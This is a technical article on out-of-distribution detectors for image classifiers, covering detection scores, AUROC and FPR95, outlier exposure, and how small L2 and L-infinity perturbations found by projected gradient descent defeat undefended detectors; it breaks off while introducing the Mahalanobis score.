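# Out-of-distribution detection under adversarial perturbation: small L2 attacks, genuine robustness and obfuscated gradients

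## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are attacked

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the data a machine learning model was trained on. An image classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle can only answer with one of those ten, so it gives one of them even for a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or a more cautious procedure can take over. Researchers call inputs like the training data *in-distribution* and all others out-of-distribution, or outliers.

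Most tests of detectors use ordinary outliers, usually unaltered pictures from another dataset. A harder test lets an adversary change each outlier so that it passes as in-distribution, but by too little to alter what the picture shows. Detectors that do very well on ordinary outliers usually fail this test, and Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, still describe state-of-the-art detectors as highly susceptible. Some detectors do seem to withstand attack, which can happen for two reasons. There may be no change within the allowed amount that fools the detector. Or there may be many, but the attack missed them because it follows gradients and the detector's gradients were missing, random or too small to guide it, a condition called *obfuscated gradients*.

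### Scores and thresholds

A detector reduces each input $x$ to one number, the detection score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $S(x) \ge \tau$, the detector accepts the input as in-distribution; otherwise, it flags it. A higher score means the input looks more in-distribution. Some papers use the opposite sign, so their formulas look reversed, but the method is the same.

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compare two detection scores, energy and softmax confidence, on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave the classifier one CIFAR-10 image and one image from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The energy score was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.11 for the SVHN image, so a threshold of 9 accepts the first and flags the second. The softmax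 confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between them.

Both scores come from the same raw outputs of the network, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each of the $K$ classes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the first score is simply the largest of them:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

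Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum softmax confidence as a baseline. They acknowledged that it is unreliable as a probability. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But detection depends on how the score ranks images, and a real digit scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time.

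The energy score drops the division and keeps the denominator:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}.$$

The softmax and energy scores are directly related: $\log S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax confidence unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. Logits tend to be higher overall for in-distribution inputs, so the softmax score discards useful information. *Catalyst* (2026), a detection method, still builds on the energy score because that score is widely used, performs well and is simple.

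Neither score directly measures whether an input came from the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue this forcefully in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier that learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane if it shares some feature that separates the two animals. They also concede that maximum softmax confidence remains highly competitive on benchmarks. This weakness helps an attacker, who only has to change some logits to pass off an outlier and need not make the image resemble anything in the training data.

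### Measuring ordinary detection

The usual summary of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Draw one in-distribution input and one outlier at random, and ask how often the in-distribution input scores higher:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(S(x_{\text{in}}) > S(x_{\text{out}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(S(x_{\text{in}}) = S(x_{\text{out}})\big).$$

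In practice, one computes the AUROC by counting pairs of one in-distribution input and one outlier, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains (with the opposite sign). A thousand inputs of each kind make a million pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the in-distribution input scores higher, with ties counting one half. Random guessing gets 50%. Values far below 50% are rare with ordinary outliers but do occur under attack. An AUROC of 10% means that the outlier scores higher in nine pairs out of ten, so the detector is worse than random guessing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing each score by its logarithm doesn't change it.

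The AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed detector uses one. The second common measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), is therefore computed at a single threshold. It is the share of outliers the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues found that switching from softmax confidence to energy cut the average FPR95 over six outlier datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six, a set of texture photographs, the FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% but the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The AUROC gap is also modest on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*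 (2026) lists an average AUROC of 81.6% for softmax confidence and 84.0% for energy, and both scores miss more than half of all outliers at the 95% setting.

FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ on which class counts as positive. The definition above treats in-distribution inputs as the positives, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and most recent work do. Some earlier papers treat outliers as the positives, so their FPR95 is the fraction of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that detects 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention.

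### Outlier exposure

Ordinary training shows a classifier no outliers, so nothing in it pushes their confidence down. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added some. Their loss for a classifier has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

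The first part is the standard cross-entropy on labelled examples, which rewards a high probability for the correct class $y$. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier $x'$. It is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. With ten classes, the maximum softmax score is then 0.1, its lowest possible value. For images, they set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 so that classification accuracy would barely drop.

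Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training on varied outliers helps a network detect new kinds of outlier because the variety forces it to learn general cues for unfamiliar input. The training outliers for their CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied set of images scraped from the web, and the test outliers came from elsewhere. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also detected emojis and street-view letters. When they used noise-distorted images as the training outliers instead, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

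Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 97.8%. Liu and colleagues, counting in-distribution inputs as the positives, measured an average FPR95 of 8.5% after outlier exposure, compared with 51.0% for the plain classifier. But the loss uses only unaltered images as outliers, so a detector trained with it still counts as *undefended*. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) reported that the AUROC of one such detector fell from 96.5% to 8.7% under attack.

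### How large a change is small?

An attacker with unlimited freedom could paste a cat over the house number. The test is only meaningful with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, a cap on the size of the change. Write $\delta$ for the change, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each pixel value, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1. Two ways of measuring $\delta$ dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

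The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The images within $\epsilon$ of the original form a ball around it, which is round for L2 and a cube for L-infinity.

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all, and for $d$ values

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4.$$

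So an L2 change of length 1.0, spread evenly, moves each value by $1/55.4 \approx 0.018$, or 4.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of image files. A common L-infinity limit for CIFAR is 8/255, and an attacker who changes every value by that much produces an L2 change of length $55.4 \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$.

These conversions assume that the change is spread evenly across all values. An L2 attacker can also concentrate it. A perturbation of L2 length 1.0 can move a hundred values by 0.1 each and leave the other 2,972 alone, or move a single value from 0 to 1. Both changes exceed an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Neither of these two balls contains the other, so resistance in one norm need not carry over to the other.

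L2 budgets depend on image size. Augustin and colleagues attack outliers with a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 7.0 on a subset of ImageNet. At the usual ImageNet size of 224 × 224 pixels, both radii allow the same change per value when the change is spread evenly, because the larger image has 49 times as many values and the square root of 49 is 7. It is also easy to measure $\epsilon$ in the wrong units. Many classifiers rescale pixel values before the first layer, and an evaluator who measures $\epsilon$ after that rescaling is testing a different budget.

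The budget should also be small enough that a perturbed outlier is still an outlier. Augustin and colleagues found that when they optimised images against their more robust classifiers, recognisable features of the target class began to appear at an L2 radius of 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They doubted whether anyone should demand robustness beyond that radius.

### Projected gradient descent

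A ball in 3,072 dimensions is too large to search exhaustively, so the standard approach is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as the main test for image classifiers. Against a detector, the attacker uses gradient ascent despite the method's name, because the aim is to raise the detection score. For an outlier $x$, an L2 budget $\epsilon$ and a step size $\eta$, the attack goes as follows.

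1. Start at $x$ itself or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla S$ at the current image. This is the backpropagation of ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are with respect to the pixel values.
3. Normalise the gradient: $u = g / \|g\|_2$.
4. Step to $z = x_{\text{current}} + \eta u$.
5. Project. If $z$ is farther than $\epsilon$ from $x$, pull it straight back to the surface of the ball, at $x + \epsilon\,(z - x)/\|z - x\|_2$.
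6. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is a valid image, and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring image from any round. If $\epsilon$ is 1.0 and the total change has length 1.2 after a step, projection multiplies every entry of the change by $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. The clipping that follows cannot push the image back out of the ball. Each original value lies between 0 and 1, so clipping either leaves an altered value unchanged or moves it closer to the original.

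Normalising the gradient fixes the step length at $\eta$, so only the gradient's direction matters. A gradient of exactly zero has no direction, so the attack stops moving there. The L-infinity version uses the sign of each gradient entry in step 3 and limits each entry of the change separately in step 5.

Mądry and colleagues tested how good PGD's solutions are by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no high outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the classifiers they tested, with a classification loss and an L-infinity ball, but it does not necessarily extend to an arbitrary detection score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that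 PGD with the usual fixed step size often stops making progress after a few iterations, so running many iterations does not guarantee a strong attack.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The third is also gradient-based, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The evaluator has nothing to tune. AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy by more than 10% on 13 of the more than 50 published models that Croce and Hein tested.

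### Two directions of attack

AutoAttack is designed to change the classifier's label, not the detector's decision. If a small change to a picture of a cat makes the classifier label it "dog", the picture still shows a cat, and a detector that accepts it has made no mistake. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), distinguishes attacks on the detector, which follow the gradient of the detection score, from attacks on the classifier, which follow the gradient of the classification loss. Because of this difference, Augustin and colleagues used only the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack on their outliers, and had it maximise confidence over 100 steps and five random restarts.

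An adversary can attack the detector in two directions, which *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a self-driving car. In an *outlier attack*, the adversary alters the image of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it. The classifier then labels it as, say, a stop sign, and the car reacts to a sign that does not exist. In an *inlier attack*, the adversary alters the image of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it, and the car fails to act on the sign. The outlier attack starts from an outlier $x$ and tries to maximize $S(x+\delta)$ over all $\delta$ within the budget, while the inlier attack starts from an in-distribution $x$ and tries to minimize it.

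A defence against attacks in one direction may give no protection against attacks in the other. Stoica and colleagues examined ODIN and PRO, two detectors that slightly perturb each input before scoring it. ODIN does this to raise the classifier's confidence, and PRO does it to lower the confidence. Each withstood attacks in one direction but remained vulnerable in the other, so calling a detector robust means little without specifying the direction of attack.

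Most work on robust detection concerns the outlier attack, in which an attacker changes an outlier within the budget to raise its score. The changed input is called an *adversarial outlier*. The worst-case AUROC is the AUROC when every outlier is replaced by the highest-scoring point in its ball and in-distribution inputs are left unchanged. An attacker who can alter both kinds of input could lower the AUROC further.

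## Measuring a detector in the worst case

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, write the worst-case AUROC as

$$\text{worst-case AUROC} = \Pr\Big(S(x_{\text{in}}) \;>\; \max_{\|x'-x_{\text{out}}\| \le \epsilon} S(x')\Big).$$

Here $x_{\text{in}}$ is a random in-distribution image, $x_{\text{out}}$ is a random outlier, and $x'$ ranges over all valid images in the ball around $x_{\text{out}}$. Meinke and colleagues use an L-infinity ball, but the formula also works for L2.

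A detector might score three in-distribution images 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and three outliers 0.30, 0.40 and 0.75. It misranks only one of the nine image-outlier pairs (0.70 against 0.75), so its ordinary AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. If the highest scores in the balls around the three outliers are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, the image at 0.95 still scores above two of them, the image at 0.85 above one and the image at 0.70 above none. The worst-case AUROC is then 3/9, or 33%.

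The maximum applies to each outlier separately. A single maximum over all outliers and all their perturbations would assign 0.97 to the whole set and give 0/9. The result would be the same even if the attacker could not perturb the other two outliers, whereas the per-outlier figure would then be 6/9. Meinke and colleagues reject this alternative because one high-scoring outlier is enough to bring the result close to zero, so it would hardly distinguish one detector from another. A limitation of the per-outlier version is that it averages over outliers, whereas a real attacker may be free to pick the one that works best.

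### Values below 50%

Under the usual treatment of ties, a detector that gives every image the same score has an AUROC of 50% at any budget, because the attacker cannot raise any score. A detector whose score depends on the image can fall much lower, because each outlier is given the highest score it can reach within the budget while the in-distribution images keep their original scores. When Meinke and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN outliers and an L-infinity budget of 0.01, its AUROC fell from 93.8% to 0.3%, meaning that almost every perturbed SVHN image scored higher than almost every CIFAR-10 image.

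Reversing the sign of the score would not fix such a detector. The reversed detector would get 6.2% on unaltered house numbers, and the attacker would push the original score down instead of up.

A worst-case AUROC means little without the ordinary AUROC. For example, a worst-case AUROC of 50% is a real achievement for a detector whose ordinary AUROC is 98%, but worthless if the ordinary AUROC is also 50%.

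Softmax confidences can round to exactly 1.0 for both real images and attacked outliers, and the usual AUC formula gives half credit for each tied pair. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) define a "conservative AUC" that gives no credit for ties, as the strict inequality above does. They found that the two versions agreed on all the models they reported, but they had seen other models where the usual formula credited a detector with separating inputs that it could not separate.

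### Guaranteed and adversarial AUROC

Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible for a realistic network, so evaluators bound it from both sides. An attack produces one particular image $x_{\text{adv}}$ in the ball, and its score cannot exceed the maximum. A mathematical proof about the network can supply a ceiling $U(x_{\text{out}})$ that no image in the ball exceeds. For every outlier,

$$S(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\le\; \max_{\|x'-x_{\text{out}}\| \le \epsilon} S(x') \;\le\; U(x_{\text{out}}).$$

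Putting the attack's scores into the AUROC gives the *adversarial AUROC*, and putting in the ceilings gives the *guaranteed AUROC*. A higher outlier score means a lower AUROC, so the order reverses:

$$\text{guaranteed AUROC} \;\le\; \text{worst-case AUROC} \;\le\; \text{adversarial AUROC}.$$

In the example, suppose an attack raises the out-of-distribution scores to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and a proof gives ceilings of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99. The adversarial AUROC is 3/9. The guaranteed AUROC is 1/9, since only the pair of 0.95 and 0.90 is certain to be ranked correctly. The worst-case AUROC lies between these two values.

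The interval between the guaranteed and adversarial AUROC can be narrow or wide. For their own CIFAR-10 detector, ProoD, with SVHN outliers, Meinke and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% and an adversarial AUROC of 54.1%, so a better attack could lower the AUROC by at most 0.8 percentage points. For a version of GOOD, the earlier detector of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the figures were 43.4% and 76.8%. A weak attack or a loose proof could explain this wider interval, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. A detector without any proof gets a guaranteed AUROC of 0%, which reflects the missing proof and isn't evidence of a flaw.

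The ordering is certain only if both figures use the same inputs. Attacks take a lot of compute, and Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each outlier set but computed their guaranteed figures on the full sets. When the two figures are close, sampling error from this difference could reverse their order.

### Weak attacks flatter detectors

Most detectors come without a proof, so their robustness can only be estimated from the adversarial AUROC. This estimate can be too high but never too low, because an attack may miss the most damaging perturbation. Suppose a weak attack raises the scores of the three outliers from 0.30, 0.40 and 0.75 to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. No pair changes order, so the adversarial AUROC is still 8/9, even though the true worst case is 3/9.

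The error can be very large. The original evaluation of ATOM, a detector trained on perturbed outliers, reported near-perfect AUROC at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published CIFAR-10 model with a stronger set of attacks and less than a third of that budget, and its AUROC on SVHN outliers fell to 8.6%.

An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine them outlier by outlier, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do, rather than report the attack with the lowest AUROC. Suppose one attack reaches 0.80, 0.40 and 0.97 on the three outliers, and another reaches 0.50, 0.90 and 0.75. Separately, they give AUROCs of 5/9 and 6/9. Taking the higher value for each outlier gives 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, which lowers the AUROC to 3/9. This requires no extra computation and still gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case AUROC.

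### Attacking the score the detector uses

An attack can also be weak because it maximises the wrong quantity, most clearly when it targets the classifier's label in a test of the detector. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, examined OSAD, a defence whose developers had tested detection this way. OSAD's detection AUROC was 81.3% under the attack on the classifier but 54.4% under an attack on the detection score itself. Its classification accuracy showed the opposite pattern, at 41.9% under the classifier attack and 77.7% under the detector attack.

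Mismatches between two detection scores are easier to overlook. Let $m$ be the class with the largest logit. An attacker who wants high softmax confidence can maximise its logarithm, since that leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The gradients for confidence and energy are

$$\nabla \log S_{\text{softmax}} = \nabla f_m - \sum_{k} p_k \nabla f_k, \qquad \nabla S_{\text{energy}} = \sum_{k} p_k \nabla f_k.$$

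The confidence attack raises the top class's logit relative to the others. The energy attack raises the logits themselves, giving the most weight to the most probable classes. As the confidence approaches 1, the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients approaches $\nabla f_m$, so the confidence gradient shrinks towards zero, while the energy gradient need not.

Augustin and colleagues used another objective when they trained their robust classifiers. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, write it as the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, and contrast it with their own method, which takes gradient steps on the energy. The cross-entropy is the same quantity that outlier exposure minimises, and in terms of the logits it equals

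$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x).$$

It measures how far the output is from uniform, which does not always rise and fall with confidence. The table shows a three-class network with logits of 2, 1 and 0, followed by three possible changes.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (start) | 0.67 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 5.41 | 1.41 |
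| 2, −3, −3 | 0.99 | 2.01 | 3.35 |
| 2, 2, −10 | 0.50 | 2.69 | 4.69 |

Adding 3 to every logit helps the attacker only against an energy detector. Pushing down the two losing classes raises the confidence to 0.99 but lowers the energy. In the last row, the cross-entropy more than triples while the confidence falls. A small perturbation may not be able to produce all of these changes in a real network, but an evaluator cannot assume that they are impossible.

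This affects how to read published comparisons between scores. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) paired one robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifier with several scores and attacked outliers at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The average AUROC over six outlier datasets was 78.5% with softmax confidence and 80.0% with energy. But the attack it describes for standard scores maximises the cross-entropy to uniform, which stays the same when a constant is added to every logit. Raising all the logits together would help an attack on energy but wouldn't increase this objective, so the 80.0% may be too high.

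Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge the problem for a score based on distances between the network's internal features. They did not build a dedicated attack for this score because the mismatched one already lowered its AUROC significantly. That reasoning is sound for showing that a detector is vulnerable, since any successful attack proves it, but not for ranking the score against others or showing that it is robust. Meinke and colleagues avoid the difficulty by maximising the detector's final score for every model they test. Their own detector combines two networks, and an image that fools only one may still get a low score.

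### Should the attacker also alter in-distribution inputs?

All the figures so far, except those for OSAD, come from attacks on outliers alone. Meinke and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, the correct output is clearer for altered outliers than for altered in-distribution images. An imperceptible change should never turn an outlier into an in-distribution input, so a detector that accepts the altered outlier is plainly wrong. An altered in-distribution image remains in-distribution if the change resembles camera noise, but other changes may make it so atypical that the detector arguably ought to flag it. Second, training for robustness around in-distribution inputs lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which discourages people from using such methods.

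Azizmalayeri and colleagues disagree. They argue that a change within a suitable budget leaves the meaning of any image intact, so the detector's answer should stay the same for both in-distribution images and outliers. They see attacking only outliers as one way earlier work made the test easier in order to protect classification accuracy. In their results for ATOM on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the average AUROC was 98.3% without an attack, 44.7% with altered outliers and 15.6% with altered in-distribution images.

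Lyons Keenan and colleagues add the practical reason that false alarms could make a self-driving car slow down or change its route unnecessarily, which would make it much less efficient and reliable.

The loss of accuracy from defending against inlier attacks is a weak reason to leave them out of a test. It explains why a developer might accept the vulnerability, but measuring the vulnerability doesn't lower accuracy. A stronger reason is that flagging an altered inlier may be the correct response, particularly when the alteration also fools the classifier. If the classifier would label an altered picture of a cat "dog", a detector that flags the picture prevents a mistake, yet an AUROC computed under inlier attack counts that flag as a failure.

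When the attacker alters both kinds of input, the measure becomes

$$\Pr\Big(\min_{\|x'-x_{\text{in}}\| \le \epsilon} S(x') \;>\; \max_{\|x''-x_{\text{out}}\| \le \epsilon} S(x'')\Big).$$

Attacking both inliers and outliers is a much harder test. Suppose an inlier attack lowers the three in-distribution scores in the earlier example to 0.78, 0.60 and 0.35. The AUROC is then 6/9 against the unaltered outliers and 0/9 against the attacked ones, compared with 3/9 when only the outliers are attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that attacking both sides effectively doubles the budget. If a change of size $\epsilon$ can move any score by at most $c$, an attack on one side can close a gap of at most $c$ between two scores, and an attack on both sides can close a gap of at most $2c$.

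With the energy score, the detector of Lyons Keenan and colleagues has an average AUROC of 91.1% without an attack, 78.2% with altered in-distribution images, 80.0% with altered outliers and 62.7% with both. They call the combined scenario "more speculative" than either attack alone, but still worth testing. Since the AUROC at the same budget depends on which inputs the attacker can change, two adversarial AUROCs can be compared only if we know which inputs were altered for each. The combined figure also doesn't show whether the errors come mainly from in-distribution images or outliers. Separate figures for the two attacks are more informative, and an operator who mainly fears wrongly accepted outliers can focus on the one for altered outliers.

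### What the AUROC hides at a fixed threshold

FPR95 also has a worst-case version, which is the share of outliers whose scores the attacker can raise to the threshold $\tau$ or above, with $\tau$ set on unaltered in-distribution inputs. The attacker can succeed on an outlier exactly when the highest score in its ball reaches $\tau$, so the scores from an adversarial AUROC test also give a lower bound on this share, without a new attack.

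The worst-case AUROC can be high even when the worst-case FPR95 is as bad as possible. Suppose the attacker can raise every outlier's score to exactly the threshold $\tau$ and no further. The detector accepts them all, so the worst-case FPR95 is 100%. But each outlier still scores below almost 95% of in-distribution inputs, so the worst-case AUROC is almost 95%.

A good FPR95, on the other hand, does ensure a good AUROC. If the attacker gets a fraction $q$ of outliers past the threshold, the remaining $1-q$ score below at least 95% of in-distribution inputs, and therefore

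$$\text{worst-case AUROC} \;\ge\; 0.95\,(1-q).$$

If 10% of outliers get through, the worst-case AUROC is at least 85.5%.

ProoD shows the difference on real data. Without an attack, it accepted 9.1% of SVHN outliers at the 95% setting. Under attack, it accepted all of them, to the precision reported, even though its guaranteed AUROC was 53.3%. The guarantee is valid, but it covers the ranking of pairs and doesn't limit how many attacked outliers pass this threshold. Meinke and colleagues report this and say that no method available at the time could usefully limit the false positive rate under attack.

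A fixed threshold also changes the dispute over in-distribution inputs. The AUROC compares the scores of altered in-distribution inputs with those of altered outliers, which is why the budget doubles. With $\tau$ fixed in advance on unaltered data, the detector judges each input separately. Altering in-distribution images then has no effect on the share of outliers it wrongly accepts, and the share of in-distribution images it wrongly flags does not depend on the outliers.

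## Why small L2 perturbations defeat undefended detectors

A perturbation of L2 length 1.0 can turn a good CIFAR-10 detector into one that ranks almost every pair of images wrongly. Augustin and colleagues measured this on three detectors, using softmax confidence as the score and averaging over six sets of outliers. AUROC fell from 94.2% to 1.6% for a plain classifier, from 96.5% to 8.7% for outlier exposure, and from 75.0% to 14.6% for JEM.

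JEM is a classifier that is also an energy-based model. Its training raises the score of real images and lowers the score of synthetic ones. It generates each synthetic image by starting from random noise and repeatedly following the score's gradient upward.

The results differ greatly between outlier sets, which the averages do not show. Each cell below gives the AUROC in per cent before and after the attack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred other classes, and the ImageNet outliers exclude the CIFAR-10 classes.

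| Outliers | Plain | Outlier exposure | JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.8 → 0.0 | 99.4 → 0.6 | 89.3 → 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6 → 0.0 | 91.4 → 2.7 | 87.6 → 19.2 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 95.6 → 0.0 | 99.6 → 4.0 | 91.6 → 20.6 |
| ImageNet | 91.6 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 1.5 | 86.7 → 21.2 |
| Smoothed noise | 94.3 → 0.0 | 99.3 → 0.0 | 83.1 → 16.5 |
| Uniform noise | 95.0 → 9.4 | 99.5 → 43.1 | 11.8 → 2.5 |

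Most of outlier exposure's remaining AUROC under attack comes from uniform noise, images in which every pixel value is random. Excluding those images, its average AUROC under attack is 1.8%, and the plain classifier's is 0.0%. So outlier exposure gives almost no protection on photographs, even where its AUROC without an attack is above 99%.

Even without an attack, JEM is more confident on uniform noise than on CIFAR-10 images in almost nine out of ten pairs. Augustin and colleagues point out that this contradicts its developers' claim that it does not confidently classify nonsensical images. On the other five sets, JEM averages 87.7% before the attack and 17.0% after it.

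JEM may do slightly better under attack because it trains on synthetic images made by a procedure that resembles PGD. This resemblance also makes JEM a borderline case of an undefended detector. But its synthetic images start from noise, and most of the attacks that matter start from photographs. In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde argue that methods that perturb outliers during training do much better because they start from real and varied images. Their comparison reuses the figures above for outlier exposure and JEM, so it does not independently replicate the collapse.

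The pattern holds for other training data. When the classifier was trained on house numbers, outlier exposure fell from 99.6% to 18.2%. It still scored 99.9% on uniform noise but averaged about 2% on the other five sets. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 14.6%, and its score on uniform noise was again far above the rest. On the ImageNet subset, at the matching radius of 7.0, the plain classifier dropped to 0.0% on all five outlier sets and outlier exposure dropped to 1.8%.

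Augustin and colleagues perturbed outliers to raise the confidence of the plain and outlier-exposure models. No visible features of the target class appeared, even at L2 radii up to 3, and the perturbed images were therefore still outliers.

### The collapse under an L-infinity budget

An L2 attacker can concentrate the perturbation in a few pixels, so a handful of large changes might explain why the detectors fail. An L-infinity budget rules this out because it caps the change to each pixel value. Meinke and colleagues set the cap at 0.01, about two and a half steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the detectors still failed. The plain CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC fell below 1% on all four outlier sets in their main comparison. The table gives the AUROC for two stronger detectors, outlier exposure and a pretrained energy-based detector from Liu and colleagues.

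| Outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1 → 6.0 | 93.8 → 2.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.2 → 0.4 | 99.3 → 0.0 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 99.5 → 15.2 | 99.5 → 6.0 |
| Smoothed noise | 99.0 → 11.3 | 99.4 → 3.5 |

These results also apply to L2 attacks. On a CIFAR image, a change of at most 0.01 per value has an L2 length of at most 55.4 × 0.01, or about 0.55. Every one of these attacks is therefore also an L2 attack of radius 0.55, a little over half the radius Augustin and colleagues use. The worst-case AUROC of these models at an L2 radius of 0.55 can't be higher than the figures in the table.

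Uniform noise is again the exception. At the same L-infinity budget, the plain classifier kept an AUROC of 83.1% on it and an outlier-exposure model kept 98.2%. Meinke and colleagues doubt that these figures reflect real robustness, because a stronger attack might lower them significantly.

An even smaller budget works when the attacker can alter both in-distribution images and outliers. Chen and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 1/255, one step on the pixel scale, and only ten iterations of PGD. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six outlier sets, the attack reduced AUROC from 91.6% to 10.3% for softmax confidence and from 98.5% to 25.1% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the AUROC of outlier exposure fell from 87.7% to 2.9%.

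Detectors did better on their third training set, photographs of German traffic signs. Outlier exposure kept an AUROC of 96.1% under attack, and even plain softmax confidence kept 73.3%. Undefended detectors can therefore remain effective when the perturbation budget is small enough and the task is easy enough. Traffic signs come in few kinds and look unlike most other pictures, which may leave a wide gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores.

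### Large pretrained models

The networks so far are small by modern standards and learned from small images. A larger network with better internal features might give a steadier score. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested this on a large Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network had been pretrained on a very large image collection and was then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the source of outliers. This pairing is hard because the two collections differ only in what the pictures show. Humans reach an AUROC of about 96% on it, and the best detection score that Fort attacked reached 98%.

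That score was the Mahalanobis distance. Let $z$ be the network's internal features for an image, $\mu_k$ the average features of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features around their class averages. The distance to class $k$ is

$$D_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k),$$

and the detection score is minus the smallest of these distances. The *relative* Mahalanobis score first subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

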